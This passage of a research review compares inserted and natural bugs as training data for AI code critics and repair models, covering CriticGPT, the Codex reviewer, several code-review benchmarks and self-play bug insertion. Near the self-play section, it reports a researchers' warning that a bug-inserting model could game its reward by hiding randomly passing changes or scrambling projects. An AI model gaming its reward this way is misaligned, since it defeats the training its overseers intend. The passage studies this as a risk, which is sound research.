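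*World Models in Words* (2026), a study of how models that process images and text reason about physical events, uses the same measure for altered reasoning and natural errors. After training, a model preferred valid reasoning 79% of the time when the alternative had been altered in ways new to the model, and 71% of the time when the alternative contained natural errors from the original model. An 8-point gap like this would be easier to interpret than CriticGPT's two different scores, but measuring transfer would also require the original model's accuracy on the same natural errors.

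McAleese and colleagues acknowledge a mismatch between inserted and natural bugs. Experiments with arithmetic suggest that matching the types of error, by asking contractors for more of the missing ones, may not be enough to fix it.

In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained small models to multiply four-digit numbers step by step. Some training examples contained a deliberate mistake, then a statement that it was a mistake, then the correct step. The researchers modelled these mistakes on ones that language models really make. To check the match, they took 100 natural mistakes by a version of Google's Gemma 3 trained only on correct examples, and generated 10,000 artificial mistakes at the same step as each one. In 99 cases, the artificial mistakes included the exact natural one.

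Even so, the Gemma model trained on deliberate mistakes recognised 83% of new artificial mistakes but 20% of natural ones. Qwen2.5, a model specialised in mathematics, recognised 100% of artificial mistakes and 78% of natural ones, but the share it corrected fell from 99% to 40%. Wu and colleagues conclude that natural mistakes depend on their context in a way the artificial ones did not. Their models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and were checking calculations they had to continue themselves, so a large critic reading someone else's program may be less affected.

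### Answers rated "flawless"

OpenAI's test on "flawless" ChatGPT answers complements Human Detected Bugs because it covered errors that a first rater had missed. Reviewers confirmed a serious problem in 24% of the answers CriticGPT had flagged, compared with 6% on a second rating without critiques.

The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT flagged, while the 6% also covers answers it would not have flagged. If CriticGPT flagged a fraction *F* of all "flawless" answers, reviewers confirmed a serious problem in 24% of those, or 0.24*F* of the total. At *F* = 10%, this is 2.4%, less than the 6% that second raters found unaided. The two methods would find equally many at *F* = 25%. The paper doesn't report *F*, so the test cannot show whether critiques uncovered more errors than asking a second person.

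The figure may also be higher because CriticGPT picked out answers that really had more errors, because its critiques helped reviewers see the errors, or because a confident critique persuaded some reviewers that a minor issue was serious. OpenAI could have separated the first reason from the other two by having people rate the flagged answers without the critiques. If those raters had marked down, say, 15% of the answers, then 9 of the 18 percentage points would be due to CriticGPT's choice of answers and the other 9 to reviewers reading its critiques.

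The test provides little evidence about transfer, because no other critic reviewed the same answers. A ChatGPT prompted to write critiques might have done just as well. Most of the tasks also didn't involve code, so the result mainly shows that CriticGPT could still criticise ordinary answers after training on programs. That ability may have come from its original training as a language model.

McAleese and colleagues also tried using the reward model to decide which answers people should review first. Prioritizing answers with high-scoring critiques raised the chance of catching a problem and reduced the rate of hallucinated problems. The scores were evidently informative beyond code, but the reward model had also learned from ordinary ChatGPT comparisons, so this broader usefulness may not have come from the inserted bugs.

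### Contest programs

On contest problems, critiques did not significantly help contractors tell solutions that passed the tests from those that failed. McAleese and colleagues attribute this to ChatGPT's many attempts having used more computing power than the critic's single one. A model that can rarely solve a problem may also have difficulty identifying why a plausible solution fails.

The presence of a correct solution may have added to the difficulty. A critique of both programs helps only if it makes the faulty one look worse, so a critic that reports problems in both regardless doesn't help. Every tampered program in CriticGPT's training data contained a bug, which could encourage it to report problems even in correct code. The unmodified code may have partly counteracted this.

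Later evidence on the computing explanation is mixed. Trębacz and colleagues varied how much computing a newer reviewer could use on each piece of code. The reviewer caught a large share of the known serious issues even with a small fraction of the computing used by the model that wrote the code. But an earlier reviewer had found all these issues and people had confirmed them, so they were not the sort that critics always miss. With less computing, the newer reviewer's catch rate also fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code, which fits the explanation of McAleese and colleagues better.

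A critic can learn to give useful advice on contest programs. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, trained one on natural bugs in a model's own solutions to 18,820 programming problems. They rewarded the critic when the model's revised solution passed the tests. On CodeContests, a set of difficult contest problems, the model solved 7.88% of problems at its first attempt, 8.36% after revising its solutions with critiques from an untrained critic, and 11.76% after revising them with critiques from the trained one.

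Xie and colleagues did not train a critic on inserted bugs for comparison, so their result doesn't show that natural bugs are better training material. They also used a different measure from OpenAI's. A model may repair a program after a vague or partly wrong critique, while a contractor choosing between two programs needs to know which one is faulty.

### The comparison OpenAI did not make

The missing experiment is a critic trained on natural bugs with reference descriptions, at the same cost as the tampered programs.

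| Training data | Practice in critiquing | Reference descriptions | Result on natural bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ChatGPT comparisons | No | No | Worse than CriticGPT without search |
| Critiques of unmodified code | Yes | No | Much worse than with tampered programs, according to GPT-4 |
| Critiques of tampered and unmodified code | Yes | For tampered programs | CriticGPT |
| Critiques of natural bugs | Yes | Yes | Not tested |

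A critic trained on natural bugs could be given the same practice in critiquing as CriticGPT, equally reliable rankings and a comparable set of human-written critiques, so that none of these could explain a difference between the two on natural bugs. If they performed equally well, tampering would be useful because it provides bugs that somebody can describe, and it would hardly matter that people had inserted them. If the critic trained on natural bugs did better, the difference would show how much the mismatch between inserted and natural bugs had worsened CriticGPT's performance.

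Researchers would still have to match the difficulty of the two sets of training bugs, because contractors had tried to insert bugs that a critic would miss. The bugs used to evaluate the critics should also come from another source, such as failing tests. Otherwise, the critic trained on bugs that raters had noticed would have the advantage of being evaluated on the same kind of bug.

The RealiT experiments included a comparison like this for early bug detectors, and training on mutants alone beat training on natural fixes alone. Researchers have made similar comparisons with language models, but outside code.

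In *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three critics using the same mathematics problems and solutions. For the first, a language model inserted errors into correct solutions and then wrote critiques of them. For the second, the model critiqued unaltered solutions, and for the third it also had a correct solution to consult. They scored each critic by how often its corrected version of a solution was right.

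| Training | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 53.0 |
| Inserted errors | 49.0 |
| Natural solutions, no correct solution to consult | 55.1 |
| Natural solutions, with a correct solution to consult | 58.3 |

In Tang and colleagues' study, training on inserted errors gave worse results than no training, even though the critiques' writer knew what each error was. They found that the inserted errors were simple and repetitive, mostly arithmetic slips and confused variables. OpenAI's contractors inserted much subtler bugs, so CriticGPT's training probably suffered less. In *OS-Oracle*, by contrast, training on constructed errors worked better than training on natural errors with unreliable labels. Which source is better seems to depend on how realistic the inserted errors are and how reliable the natural errors' labels are.

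Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) come closer to the missing experiment in *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*. They trained small critics to detect when a model had misquoted a table or left out part of it. They trained one critic on a model's real mistakes and another on mistakes inserted by four kinds of rule, then tested both on real mistakes. Training on real mistakes raised a combined measure of precision and catch rate from 69.51% to 78.16%. Training on inserted mistakes improved the critic on answers from the same model or the same collection of tables as its training data, but made it worse on financial tables and on answers from a different type of model.

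This is roughly what we would expect if training on inserted errors taught some general skill along with habits that fail on other errors. However, the critic trained on real mistakes had another advantage. The language model that labelled its training data also labelled the test, with access to the correct answers, so the critic may have learned some of that model's labelling habits.

Cost is an obstacle to such an experiment with code. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) note in *FindTheFlaws* that accurate descriptions of errors in long answers are slow and expensive to produce. They released five collections of answers with experts' notes on the errors, including one for coding. OpenAI already had some suitable data, because raters had described the errors in Human Detected Bugs during their ordinary work, but the experiment would have needed enough for both training and testing.

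The contractors' median time per review was about 50 minutes. If they found a serious natural bug in one review out of three, each described bug would take about 150 minutes of work. If inserting and describing a bug took 50 minutes, 2,500 hours of work would yield 3,000 inserted bugs or 1,000 natural ones, so each natural bug would have to be worth three inserted ones to justify the extra time.

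## OpenAI's Codex reviewer and other reviewers on bugs in real projects

CriticGPT reviewed one block of code at a time. In 2025, OpenAI released a reviewer for whole software projects as part of Codex, a coding agent, which is a language model that can open files, run commands and edit code. (The company's early code model was also called Codex.) The reviewer comments on pull requests from ordinary software work, so nearly all the bugs in them are natural.

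### How the Codex reviewer works

The reviewer runs on GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for programming, and its successors. According to OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), the reviewer compares the stated purpose of a pull request with the actual changes, traces how the changed code interacts with the rest of the project, and runs code and tests to check its conclusions.

Trębacz and colleagues, who described OpenAI's Codex reviewer in December 2025, write that CriticGPT was unsuitable for deployment because OpenAI had designed it for simpler tasks. The new reviewer can reason before answering, use tools and read the whole repository, and it has targets for precision and speed. Most earlier reviewers saw only the changed lines and perhaps a little of the code around them. This is fast, but it hides many of the ways a change can break code elsewhere.

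OpenAI compared versions of its reviewer by having experienced engineers judge their comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. Given only the changed lines, GPT-5 found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. With access to the repository and the ability to run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for code review further improved the results, mainly by reducing the share of incorrect or unimportant comments.

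That last improvement came from training and appeared on natural code, but neither publication mentions inserted bugs or describes the reviewer's training data. The Codex reviewer therefore shows what a reviewer can do with natural bugs, but provides no evidence about whether skills learned from inserted bugs transfer to them. In a talk about the system, Trębacz says developers' responses to comments could provide further training signals, which would come mostly from natural bugs.

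### When a comment is worth making

Trębacz and colleagues want the reviewer to make comments that maximise this quantity:

P(correct) × *S* − *V* − P(incorrect) × *F*

Here *S* is the cost that a correct comment saves, *V* is the cost of having a person check the comment, and *F* is the damage from a false alarm. The developer pays the cost of checking whether or not the comment is right. If *p* is the probability that it is right, the comment is worth making when

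*p* > (*V* + *F*) ÷ (*S* + *F*).

Suppose checking a review comment takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 5. If a correct comment would save an hour, it is worth making when it has more than a 23% chance of being right. If it would save only 12 minutes, the threshold is 88%. If it would save less than 10 minutes, it is never worth making. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of pointing out a typo in a code comment in someone's personal research notebook.

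A reviewer that follows this rule will deliberately leave out some real bugs, so its catch rate understates how many it can detect.

### How often authors act on its comments

The Codex reviewer comments on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex. Authors change their code after 46% of these comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. Across OpenAI's engineering work, they do so after 52.7% of comments. Trębacz and colleagues don't give the share of human-written pull requests that receive comments, so it is unclear whether the reviewer finds problems more often in Codex's code.

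A code change after a review comment is weak evidence that the comment identified a real bug. An author may accept a harmless suggestion because it is easier than arguing, especially when Codex can make the change for them. Authors also sometimes reject correct comments, as Trębacz nearly did with her own code, or put off fixing a real problem.

Two reviewers can therefore have the same rate of changes but different precision. Suppose each makes 100 comments. Of the first reviewer's comments, 60 describe real bugs, and code authors act on 45 of those and 8 of the others. Of the second reviewer's comments, 40 describe real bugs, and code authors act on 36 of those and 17 of the others. Both reviewers have a rate of 53%, but their precision is 60% and 40%. Neither the rate nor precision measures how many bugs a reviewer missed.

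The difference between 46% and 53% is also hard to interpret. The reviewer may be less accurate on Codex's code, but the person responsible for a Codex-written pull request may also know the code less well and respond differently to comments. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both, but acknowledge that the two groups may differ in other ways.

OpenAI compared the two kinds of code more directly by using issues in its own code that an earlier reviewer had found and the pull request's author had confirmed. It measured how many of these issues a newer model, GPT-5.1-Codex, found with different amounts of computing. The model consistently found a larger share of them in human-written code than in Codex-written code. One possible reason is that the same underlying model writes and reviews the Codex code, so it could overlook the same special case both times.

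An earlier reviewer found all the issues used in the test, so both catch rates are probably too high. If that reviewer also had trouble finding bugs in Codex's code, the test left out many of the hardest ones there, and the real gap could be wider.

### Bugs that reviewers noticed and bugs they missed

Other researchers have tested reviewers on bugs that programmers later fixed. These tests, too, measure ability on natural bugs, not transfer.

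*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, October 2026) presents CRBugBench, a set of 1,000 review tasks from 98 open-source projects. In about half the tasks, a human reviewer had pointed out the bug before the pull request was merged into the project. In the rest, someone reported the bug after the merge, and the researchers traced the later fix back to the pull request that had introduced the bug.

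Each model received a copy of the project, the proposed change and its description, but no indication that there was a bug. It could search the project and run code, and it ranked its comments by severity. Three language models then judged by majority vote whether each comment described the known bug. The table gives the share of bugs each reviewer caught in its first five comments.

| Model | Noticed before merge (%) | Found after merge (%) | Average comments, before / after |
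|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6 | 64.2 | 5.8 / 6.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0 | 46.6 | 2.7 / 2.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6 | 49.0 | 2.7 / 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1 | 36.4 | 2.1 / 2.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 54.7 | 33.4 | 2.7 / 3.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0 | 23.0 | 2.6 / 3.2 |

All ten models in the study caught more of the bugs that a human reviewer had noticed than of those reviewers had missed, by 15 to 23 percentage points. This matters for CriticGPT because OpenAI's natural test set contained only bugs that a rater had noticed. Claude Opus 5, for example, caught 79.6% of the noticed bugs but 71.9% of all bugs. The effect could be larger or smaller for ChatGPT's short programs. Some of the gap may come from errors in tracing bugs back to their origin, although Yang and colleagues judged 37 of 40 randomly chosen tasks to be valid.

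The best catch rate rose from 47.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 71.9% with Claude Opus 5, released about five months later. Part of this improvement came from writing more comments. When only each model's top-ranked comment was counted, the average catch rate rose much less, from about 36% to 42%. Yang and colleagues report how many comments the models made but not how many were false, so it is unclear how much less precise the longer reviews were. Most of Claude Opus 5's comments were probably about something other than the known bug. They could have described other real bugs, nitpicks or hallucinated bugs.

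The six large models opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of reviews and commented on that file in 80.2%, but they identified the bug in only 56.2%. In one task from the browser-testing project Selenium, every model accepted a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request's description both stated what it was supposed to do. Running code can expose such a mismatch between intended and actual behavior, but the models ran code in only about 8% of their turns.

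Yang and colleagues also collected 800 tasks from two very large private repositories at one company, where performance was up to 25.5% lower than on the open-source tasks. Only 22.8% of the bugs in the private tasks were visible in the changed lines alone, compared with 46.1% in the open-source tasks. This difference explained about a fifth of the drop. The private code could not have been in the models' training data, but some of the open-source projects and their later fixes may have been.

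### Catch rates and useless comments in CR-Bench-v2

In CR-Bench-v2, published in November 2026, Pereira and colleagues estimated false reports as well as catch rates on their 174 bugs, all traced back from later fixes. They tested four models, first with a single review and then with a review that the model revised after rereading the change for bugs it had missed. The models saw only the changed lines and the pull request's description, and could not run code or use tools.

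Three language models judged whether each comment described the known bug, made a valid point about something else, or was noise, meaning wrong, irrelevant or impossible to act on. The catch rates below are averages across the three judges. The last two columns give the share of comments that the most generous judge and the strictest judge labeled as noise.

| Reviewer | Known bugs caught (%) | Noise, GPT-5.4 as judge (%) | Noise, DeepSeek V4 Flash as judge (%) |
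|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, single review | 28.9 | 0.9 | 22.2 |
| GPT-5.2, revised review | 33.0 | 0.6 | 19.6 |
| GPT-5-mini, single review | 23.4 | 4.5 | 63.4 |
| GPT-5-mini, revised review | 33.7 | 2.5 | 58.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B, single review | 14.0 | 9.5 | 64.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, revised review | 21.6 | 8.0 | 61.3 |

Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, caught only 8.1% of the known bugs, although the judges on average considered 78% of its comments useful. A team that judged it only by the usefulness of its comments would overestimate how many bugs it catches.

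The judges agreed fairly well about catch rates but not about noise. One judge called fewer than 5% of GPT-5-mini's comments noise, while another called over 60% of the same comments noise. This may be partly because the instructions gave the judges a description of the known bug, the names of the files changed in its fix and the comment, but not the code under review. The judges could check whether a comment matched the description, but had little basis for deciding whether a comment about a different problem was true.

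People also found the task difficult. Three experienced developers labelled 60 comments by GPT-5.2, and each pair agreed on between 48% and 75% of them. The noise rates are therefore useful for comparing reviewers under the same judge, but they are poor estimates of how often a reviewer hallucinates bugs.

Revising the review raised the catch rate of all four models and lowered the share of their comments that were noise. In March, *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) had concluded from tests of two models that pushing an agent to find more bugs increased noise. The number of useless comments can rise even as their share falls, if the agent also writes enough additional useful ones. GPT-5.2's revised reviews contained about 1,600 comments on the 174 pull requests, or about nine for a developer to read on each, and caught roughly 57 of the known bugs.

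The best catch rate in CR-Bench-v2 is about half that of Claude Opus 5 on CRBugBench's post-merge bugs. Much of this difference is probably due to the stronger models in CRBugBench. GPT-5-mini, the only model in both studies, caught about a third of the post-merge bugs in each, though in CR-Bench-v2 it needed the revision step to reach that rate. The comparison is rough because CRBugBench let reviewers search the whole project and counted only their first five comments.

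### Agents that have to notice their own bugs

In Foresight-SWE, a third benchmark, agents write the code themselves. For *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 212 pairs of pull requests from 35 open-source projects. In each pair, the first pull request completed a task but introduced a bug, and the second fixed it, typically about three months later. The agent received only the task from the first pull request. Patel and colleagues then ran the agent's code against the tests for that task and the tests that programmers had added with the later fix.

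On average, the eleven models completed 60.7% of the tasks, but completed only 14.8% while also avoiding the bug that was discovered later. About three quarters of the otherwise successful solutions therefore failed the tests for that bug. One task required changing the order of two operations in a Python library. Users often supplied a generator, which can be read only once, and the new order made the library read it twice. All eleven models made this mistake, although the later fix changed only one line.

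When Patel and colleagues described a bug and asked for a fix, five of the models succeeded 91.2% of the time on average. The same five had completed the original task and avoided the bug only 19.9% of the time. Fixing a described bug was often easier than doing the original task, but the size of the difference suggests that the main obstacle was noticing the bug, which a good critique could help with.

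Patel and colleagues also had three models review their own finished code with the review commands built into Claude Code and Codex, and fix any problems they found. The paper's introduction says that code-review skills did not increase the share of tasks completed without the later bug, but its detailed results show an increase for all three models. The task counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

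| Model | Completed, before → after self-review | Completed without the later bug, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 165 → 145 | 52 → 76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 179 → 148 | 39 → 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 127 → 121 | 36 → 39 |

With self-review, Claude Opus 5 avoided the later bug in 24 more tasks but completed 20 fewer tasks overall. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the later bug in 12 more tasks but completed 31 fewer. The agents may have failed some tasks because they broke working code while trying to fix hallucinated bugs, and others because they repaired real bugs incorrectly. The test results do not separate these two causes.

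Patel and colleagues chose only tasks on which a human programmer had introduced a bug that got through review. Every task therefore contained a known pitfall, so the 14.8% figure does not estimate how often agents write sound code in ordinary work.

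## Training on bugs inserted by models

McAleese and colleagues proposed training models to insert bugs that look more like the mistakes models make on their own, but left this to future work.

Several groups have since had models insert bugs on a large scale, but they trained models to repair the bugs, not to write critiques, so their results are only indirect evidence about critics. A repair model usually receives failing tests or a description of the problem, whereas a critic has to notice the bug without help. A repair model also trains only on broken programs, so it never learns to leave correct code alone. The experiments are still useful because they compare different sources of training bugs, and tests can score the repairs automatically.

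### Asking for a bug or for a feature

*BugPilot* gave Claude Sonnet 4, working as a coding agent, copies of 128 Python projects and tried two kinds of instruction. In BugInstruct, the agent was told to insert a subtle bug that would make an existing test fail. In FeatAdd, it was told to add a new feature without breaking anything, and *BugPilot* kept the cases in which an existing test failed anyway.

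FeatAdd collects natural bugs, because the agent was trying to write correct code. Some may be less accidental than others, since the researchers asked the model to keep changing the code if every test still passed, according to a diagram caption in the paper.

A language model sorted the bugs into ten types. FeatAdd's bugs were spread fairly evenly across the types, much like bugs from real projects. Most BugInstruct bugs involved outdated shared data or objects that one part of a program changed without another part expecting it. The researchers treat this lack of variety as a weakness of inserting bugs on purpose, but the BugInstruct prompt probably contributed, since all five of its examples were of this general kind. The prompt also asked for bugs that nobody could reliably find by reading the code, and such bugs would be poor training material for a critic that can only read.

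To compare the bugs as training data, the researchers first trained an open model, Qwen3-32B, on 5,621 successful repairs by Claude Sonnet 4. The bugs came from two existing collections. R2E-Gym undoes changes that programmers made to real projects, and SWE-smith uses rules and language models to alter working code. They then trained copies of the model, each on about 1,200 more repairs of bugs from a single source, and tested them on the 500 real issues in SWE-bench Verified.

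| Source of the extra bugs | Net lines added by the average bug | Bugs repaired by Claude Sonnet 4 (%) | Score on real issues after extra training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | – | 49.9 |
| R2E-Gym | 36.0 | 63.5 | 50.7 |
| SWE-smith | −3.2 | 65.9 | 50.5 |
| BugInstruct | 12.4 | 54.6 | 49.9 |
| FeatAdd | 415.9 | 41.4 | 51.9 |

Training on BugInstruct's inserted bugs did not improve the score, while training on FeatAdd's accidental bugs raised it by 2 points, or about 10 issues. These are averages of three runs, but the gain is small and did not recur with a 14-billion-parameter model, whose score fell from 41.1% to 40.4% after it was trained to imitate repairs of FeatAdd bugs. Reinforcement learning on the bugs did raise that model's score, to 42.2%. The best 32-billion-parameter model, FrogBoss, reached 54.6% after training on about 9,000 repairs of bugs from R2E-Gym,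 SWE-smith and FeatAdd.

FeatAdd's bugs were the hardest for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 to repair, although BugInstruct's were harder for GPT-4o. The size of the changes may explain part of the difficulty. The average FeatAdd bug added 416 lines, about half of them documentation, compared with about 6 lines for the real bugs in SWE-bench Verified.

Some FeatAdd cases are not bugs. In one published example, a test in Pygments, a library that colours source code, failed with the message "congrats, you improved a contrast!" The test compares colour contrasts with stored values, which only needed updating. In another, the agent had added a new category of data to Faker, a library that generates fake data, and a test failed because its list of expected categories was out of date. A critic trained to report such cases as bugs would learn to make false reports.

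FeatAdd also uses far more tokens than simply asking a model to insert a bug. *SWE-at-Scale* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured an average of 2.29 million input and output tokens per bug for FeatAdd, compared with roughly 4,000 to 10,000 for the direct request. Many attempts to add a feature produced no usable bug. *BugPilot* predicts that this problem will grow, since better models will break fewer tests by accident.

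Chen and colleagues also asked three software engineers to compare synthetic bugs with real ones and choose which they would be more likely to see in practice. The engineers rated FeatAdd's bugs as fairly realistic and bugs made by simply asking a model for one as much less realistic. Simply asking also produced repeated bugs, and after 200 attempts per file with one model, only 62% of the usable bugs were distinct.

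Chen and colleagues' own method comes close to what McAleese and colleagues had proposed. They reversed 13,407 real bug fixes and trained a small model to turn the corrected code back into the faulty code. With 200 attempts per file, 88% of this model's usable bugs were distinct. The engineers preferred its bugs to real ones 55.9% of the time, and preferred bugs from a version that first describes the bug in words 61.2% of the time. A synthetic bug can't really be more realistic than a real one, so the engineers were probably judging which bug looked more typical. The model learned from programmers' mistakes rather than language models', and Chen and colleagues did not train a critic or a repair model on the bugs it produced.

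### One model that inserts and repairs bugs

In BugPilot, the bugs stay the same while the repair model improves. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, instead had one model keep producing new bugs for itself to repair. They started with Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model from Meta, and trained it on real software projects as follows:

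1. The model explores a project, works out how to run its tests, and changes the code so that some of them fail. It then removes or weakens tests that would reveal the bug.
2. An automatic check confirms that the tests passed before the change and that some fail afterwards. It also restores each changed file separately to make sure that every one contributes to the failure.
3. The same model, with a different prompt, receives the broken project and the missing tests. It typically makes eight separate attempts at a repair.
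4. Each repair earns +1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. The bug earns a reward that depends on how many attempts succeeded.

If *s* is the share of successful repairs, the reward for inserting the bug is

- −1 if the bug fails the automatic check,
- −0.8 if *s* is 0 or 1,
- 1 − 1.8*s* otherwise.

A bug that the model repairs in one of eight attempts earns a reward of 0.775, and one that it repairs in seven earns −0.575. The reward therefore favours bugs that are hard but not impossible. The best target is a bug that the model has about a 20% chance of repairing on each attempt, because harder bugs too often look impossible. With a 5% chance, all eight attempts fail about 66% of the time, compared with 17% of the time with a 20% chance.

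When Wei and colleagues only asked for bugs, the model produced trivial one-line changes, such as replacing `var = 0` with `var = 1`. They got better results by telling it to remove substantial pieces of code, and the best results by mixing this with instructions to undo selected changes from the project's history. Undoing an old fix can bring back a natural bug, so the best training mixture did not consist only of newly invented bugs.

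When the model's attempted fix left the project broken in a new way, Wei and colleagues also gave it the broken code as another bug to solve. They call these "higher-order" bugs and compare them to the mistakes developers make unintentionally. The model made these mistakes while trying to write correct code, so they are partly natural, although the code may still contain the original inserted bug. Wei and colleagues stopped after one round of reuse, and their published comparisons do not separately measure how much these bugs helped.

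The full training raised the model's score by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. Both benchmarks contain issues that people reported in ordinary language, which the model had never seen during this training. Wei and colleagues put the typical standard error of a comparison on SWE-bench Verified at about 2 points, so the 10.4-point gain is very unlikely to be due to chance, though BugPilot's 2-point gain from FeatAdd could be.

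This is good evidence that training on inserted bugs helps models repair natural ones. Wei and colleagues also trained a comparison model in the same software environments, using human-reported issues and their tests. It had similar practice in exploring projects and running code, but it scored lower throughout training than the self-play model, which set and solved its own problems. Self-play may have worked better because it constantly supplied new bugs. A model that practised only on stored bugs from earlier self-play runs did worse than one that kept generating new ones. A model that practised only inserting bugs became worse at repairing them.

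The reward for difficulty made little difference. When Wei and colleagues rewarded every bug that passed the automatic check, regardless of how often the model could repair it, the final results were almost as good. They suspect that a single success rate gives the model too little information to learn what makes a bug suitably difficult.

In *SWE-growth*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gained much less from their own implementation of Self-play SWE-RL, which used a different model. The model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 27.7% to 29.1%, about as much as scores vary between test runs. They also examined 63 generated bugs, with four repair attempts for each. The model failed every attempt on 47 bugs and succeeded every time on 3. The training algorithm compares better and worse attempts at the same bug, so the model could learn nothing from these 50 bugs (79%).

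Wei and colleagues warn that a very capable bug inserter could earn high rewards without helping the repair model improve. It might add code that makes the tests pass at random 20% of the time, then scramble the whole project until nobody could find the change. The repair model's success rate would stay at 20%, the inserter's ideal level, whatever the repair model learned. The inserter could also keep using one type of bug and hide it more deeply as the repair model improved. Wei and colleagues did not report this happening in their experiments, but they recommend basing the bugs on varied real code and limiting how far the inserter departs from its original behaviour.

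### The same tasks with bugs from four sources

Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, observed a milder form of this problem. To measure it, they built BugSourceBench, which has several faulty programs for each task, all scored by the same tests. The tasks come from BigCodeBench, a collection of Python problems that make heavy use of common libraries. The faulty programs come from four sources:

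- Annotators made one to four small edits to a correct solution.
- GPT-5 mini wrote an incorrect solution, and annotators edited it but kept it incorrect.
- Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote an incorrect solution.
- gpt-oss-20b, a stronger model, wrote an incorrect solution.

Annotators inserted the bugs that Choi and colleagues call "human" and treat as realistic by editing correct solutions, so these bugs are much like those from CriticGPT's tampering. The unedited errors of Qwen and gpt-oss are natural, because they come from attempts to solve the task. The bugs in the edited GPT-5 mini programs are a mixture of the two.

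One task asks for a statistical analysis of "the sum of rows" of a table. The correct solution adds up the numbers within each row. The annotator's version keeps this step but sets the number of components to ten, when the data allow only one. Qwen and gpt-oss both added the rows to each other, which gives a total for each column. The annotator's bug is an odd setting in an otherwise correct program, whereas the models misunderstood the task, or at least chose a different reading of an ambiguous phrase.

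Choi and colleagues' tests of existing models show that this difference matters for critics. They asked GPT-5.2 to repair each program, first with only the task description and the code, then with the failing tests' output as well. The table gives the percentage of programs it repaired.

| GPT-5.2 received | Annotators' bugs | Edited GPT-5 mini errors | Qwen errors | gpt-oss errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
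| Task and program | 67.7 | 36.2 | 19.7 | 17.3 |
| Task, program and failing tests | 67.7 | 53.5 | 44.9 | 50.4 |

Without test output, which is closer to a critic's situation, GPT-5.2 repaired more than three times as many inserted bugs as natural ones. Test output made no overall difference to GPT-5.2's success on inserted bugs but more than doubled its success on natural ones. Much of the difficulty of natural bugs therefore seems to be working out what is wrong or what the tests expect.

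The comparison uses the same tasks, but it does not isolate the effect of inserting a bug on purpose. Annotators started with a correct solution, so most of the code still shows how to do the task. A solution from Qwen or gpt-oss may have several faults or use the wrong approach throughout. A repair has to fix every fault, whereas a critique could earn credit for pointing out one.

### Early gains and later decline

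Choi and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to insert and repair bugs. For each of 900 training tasks, the model received a correct solution and could edit it freely, as long as the program still ran and failed at least one test. It then made four attempts to repair each bug. The reward for inserting a bug was

- −1 if the bug was invalid,
- −0.2 if all four repairs failed or all four succeeded,
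- 1 if one, two or three repairs succeeded.

This reward does not favour bugs that resemble real mistakes. Choi and colleagues found that the generated bugs became harder during training and that the model became better at repairing them. Its performance on the BugSourceBench programs improved at first but later declined, most clearly on the two kinds of bug that annotators had made or edited. Choi and colleagues attribute the decline to the model adapting to generated bugs that had become less realistic.

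Using separate models to insert and repair the bugs did not remove the problem. Wei and colleagues had reported steady improvement, perhaps because instructions to remove code or restore old changes tied their bugs more closely to real projects. But the two studies used very different models and tasks, which could also explain the different results.

To reduce drift, Choi and colleagues collected 900 reference bugs from tasks outside the test set, in equal numbers from the four sources. They used these bugs in two ways and call the combined method Anchored Self-Play.

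They first changed the reward for inserting bugs. A separate model converted each edit into a list of numbers that represents its content, so that similar edits have similar lists. Choi and colleagues measured how close each generated edit was to its five nearest reference edits and added a small bonus or penalty:

reward = original reward + 0.2 × (similarity − recent average similarity).

They limited the term in brackets to a fixed range so that similarity could not outweigh validity and difficulty. They also subtracted the recent average, so a bug earns a bonus only if it resembles the reference bugs more than the model's recent output did.

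Earlier work provides some evidence that synthetic bugs are more useful for training when they resemble real ones. *RXSynth* (2026), a study of bugs that crash Java programs, cites work by Alrashedy and colleagues in which a small set of synthetic bugs chosen for their similarity to real bugs was better training data than a larger unfiltered set.

Choi and colleagues also replaced some of the generated bugs with reference bugs during repair training. Early bug detectors had likewise improved when researchers trained them on inserted bugs and then on natural ones, whereas Choi and colleagues mixed the two kinds throughout training. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of repair agents, describes mixing real and synthetic tasks as a recent trend. Inserting bugs takes little effort because researchers can reuse one working project many times, but according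 to the survey, the results are less like the problems users report.

### How much the reference bugs helped

The table shows the percentage of test programs that each version of Qwen repaired in one attempt, with the failing tests available. There were 127 programs from each source.

| Training | Annotators' bugs | Edited GPT-5 mini errors | Qwen errors | gpt-oss errors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
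| None | 58.3 | 30.8 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 25.8 |
| Repair only | 58.3 | 30.7 | 10.2 | 12.6 | 27.9 |
| Plain self-play | 63.7 | 31.5 | 8.7 | 12.6 | 29.1 |
| Anchored Self-Play | 65.0 | 37.0 | 21.3 | 21.3 | 36.1 |

In the "repair only" version, an untrained copy of Qwen inserted the bugs, and the model practised repairing them along with the reference bugs.

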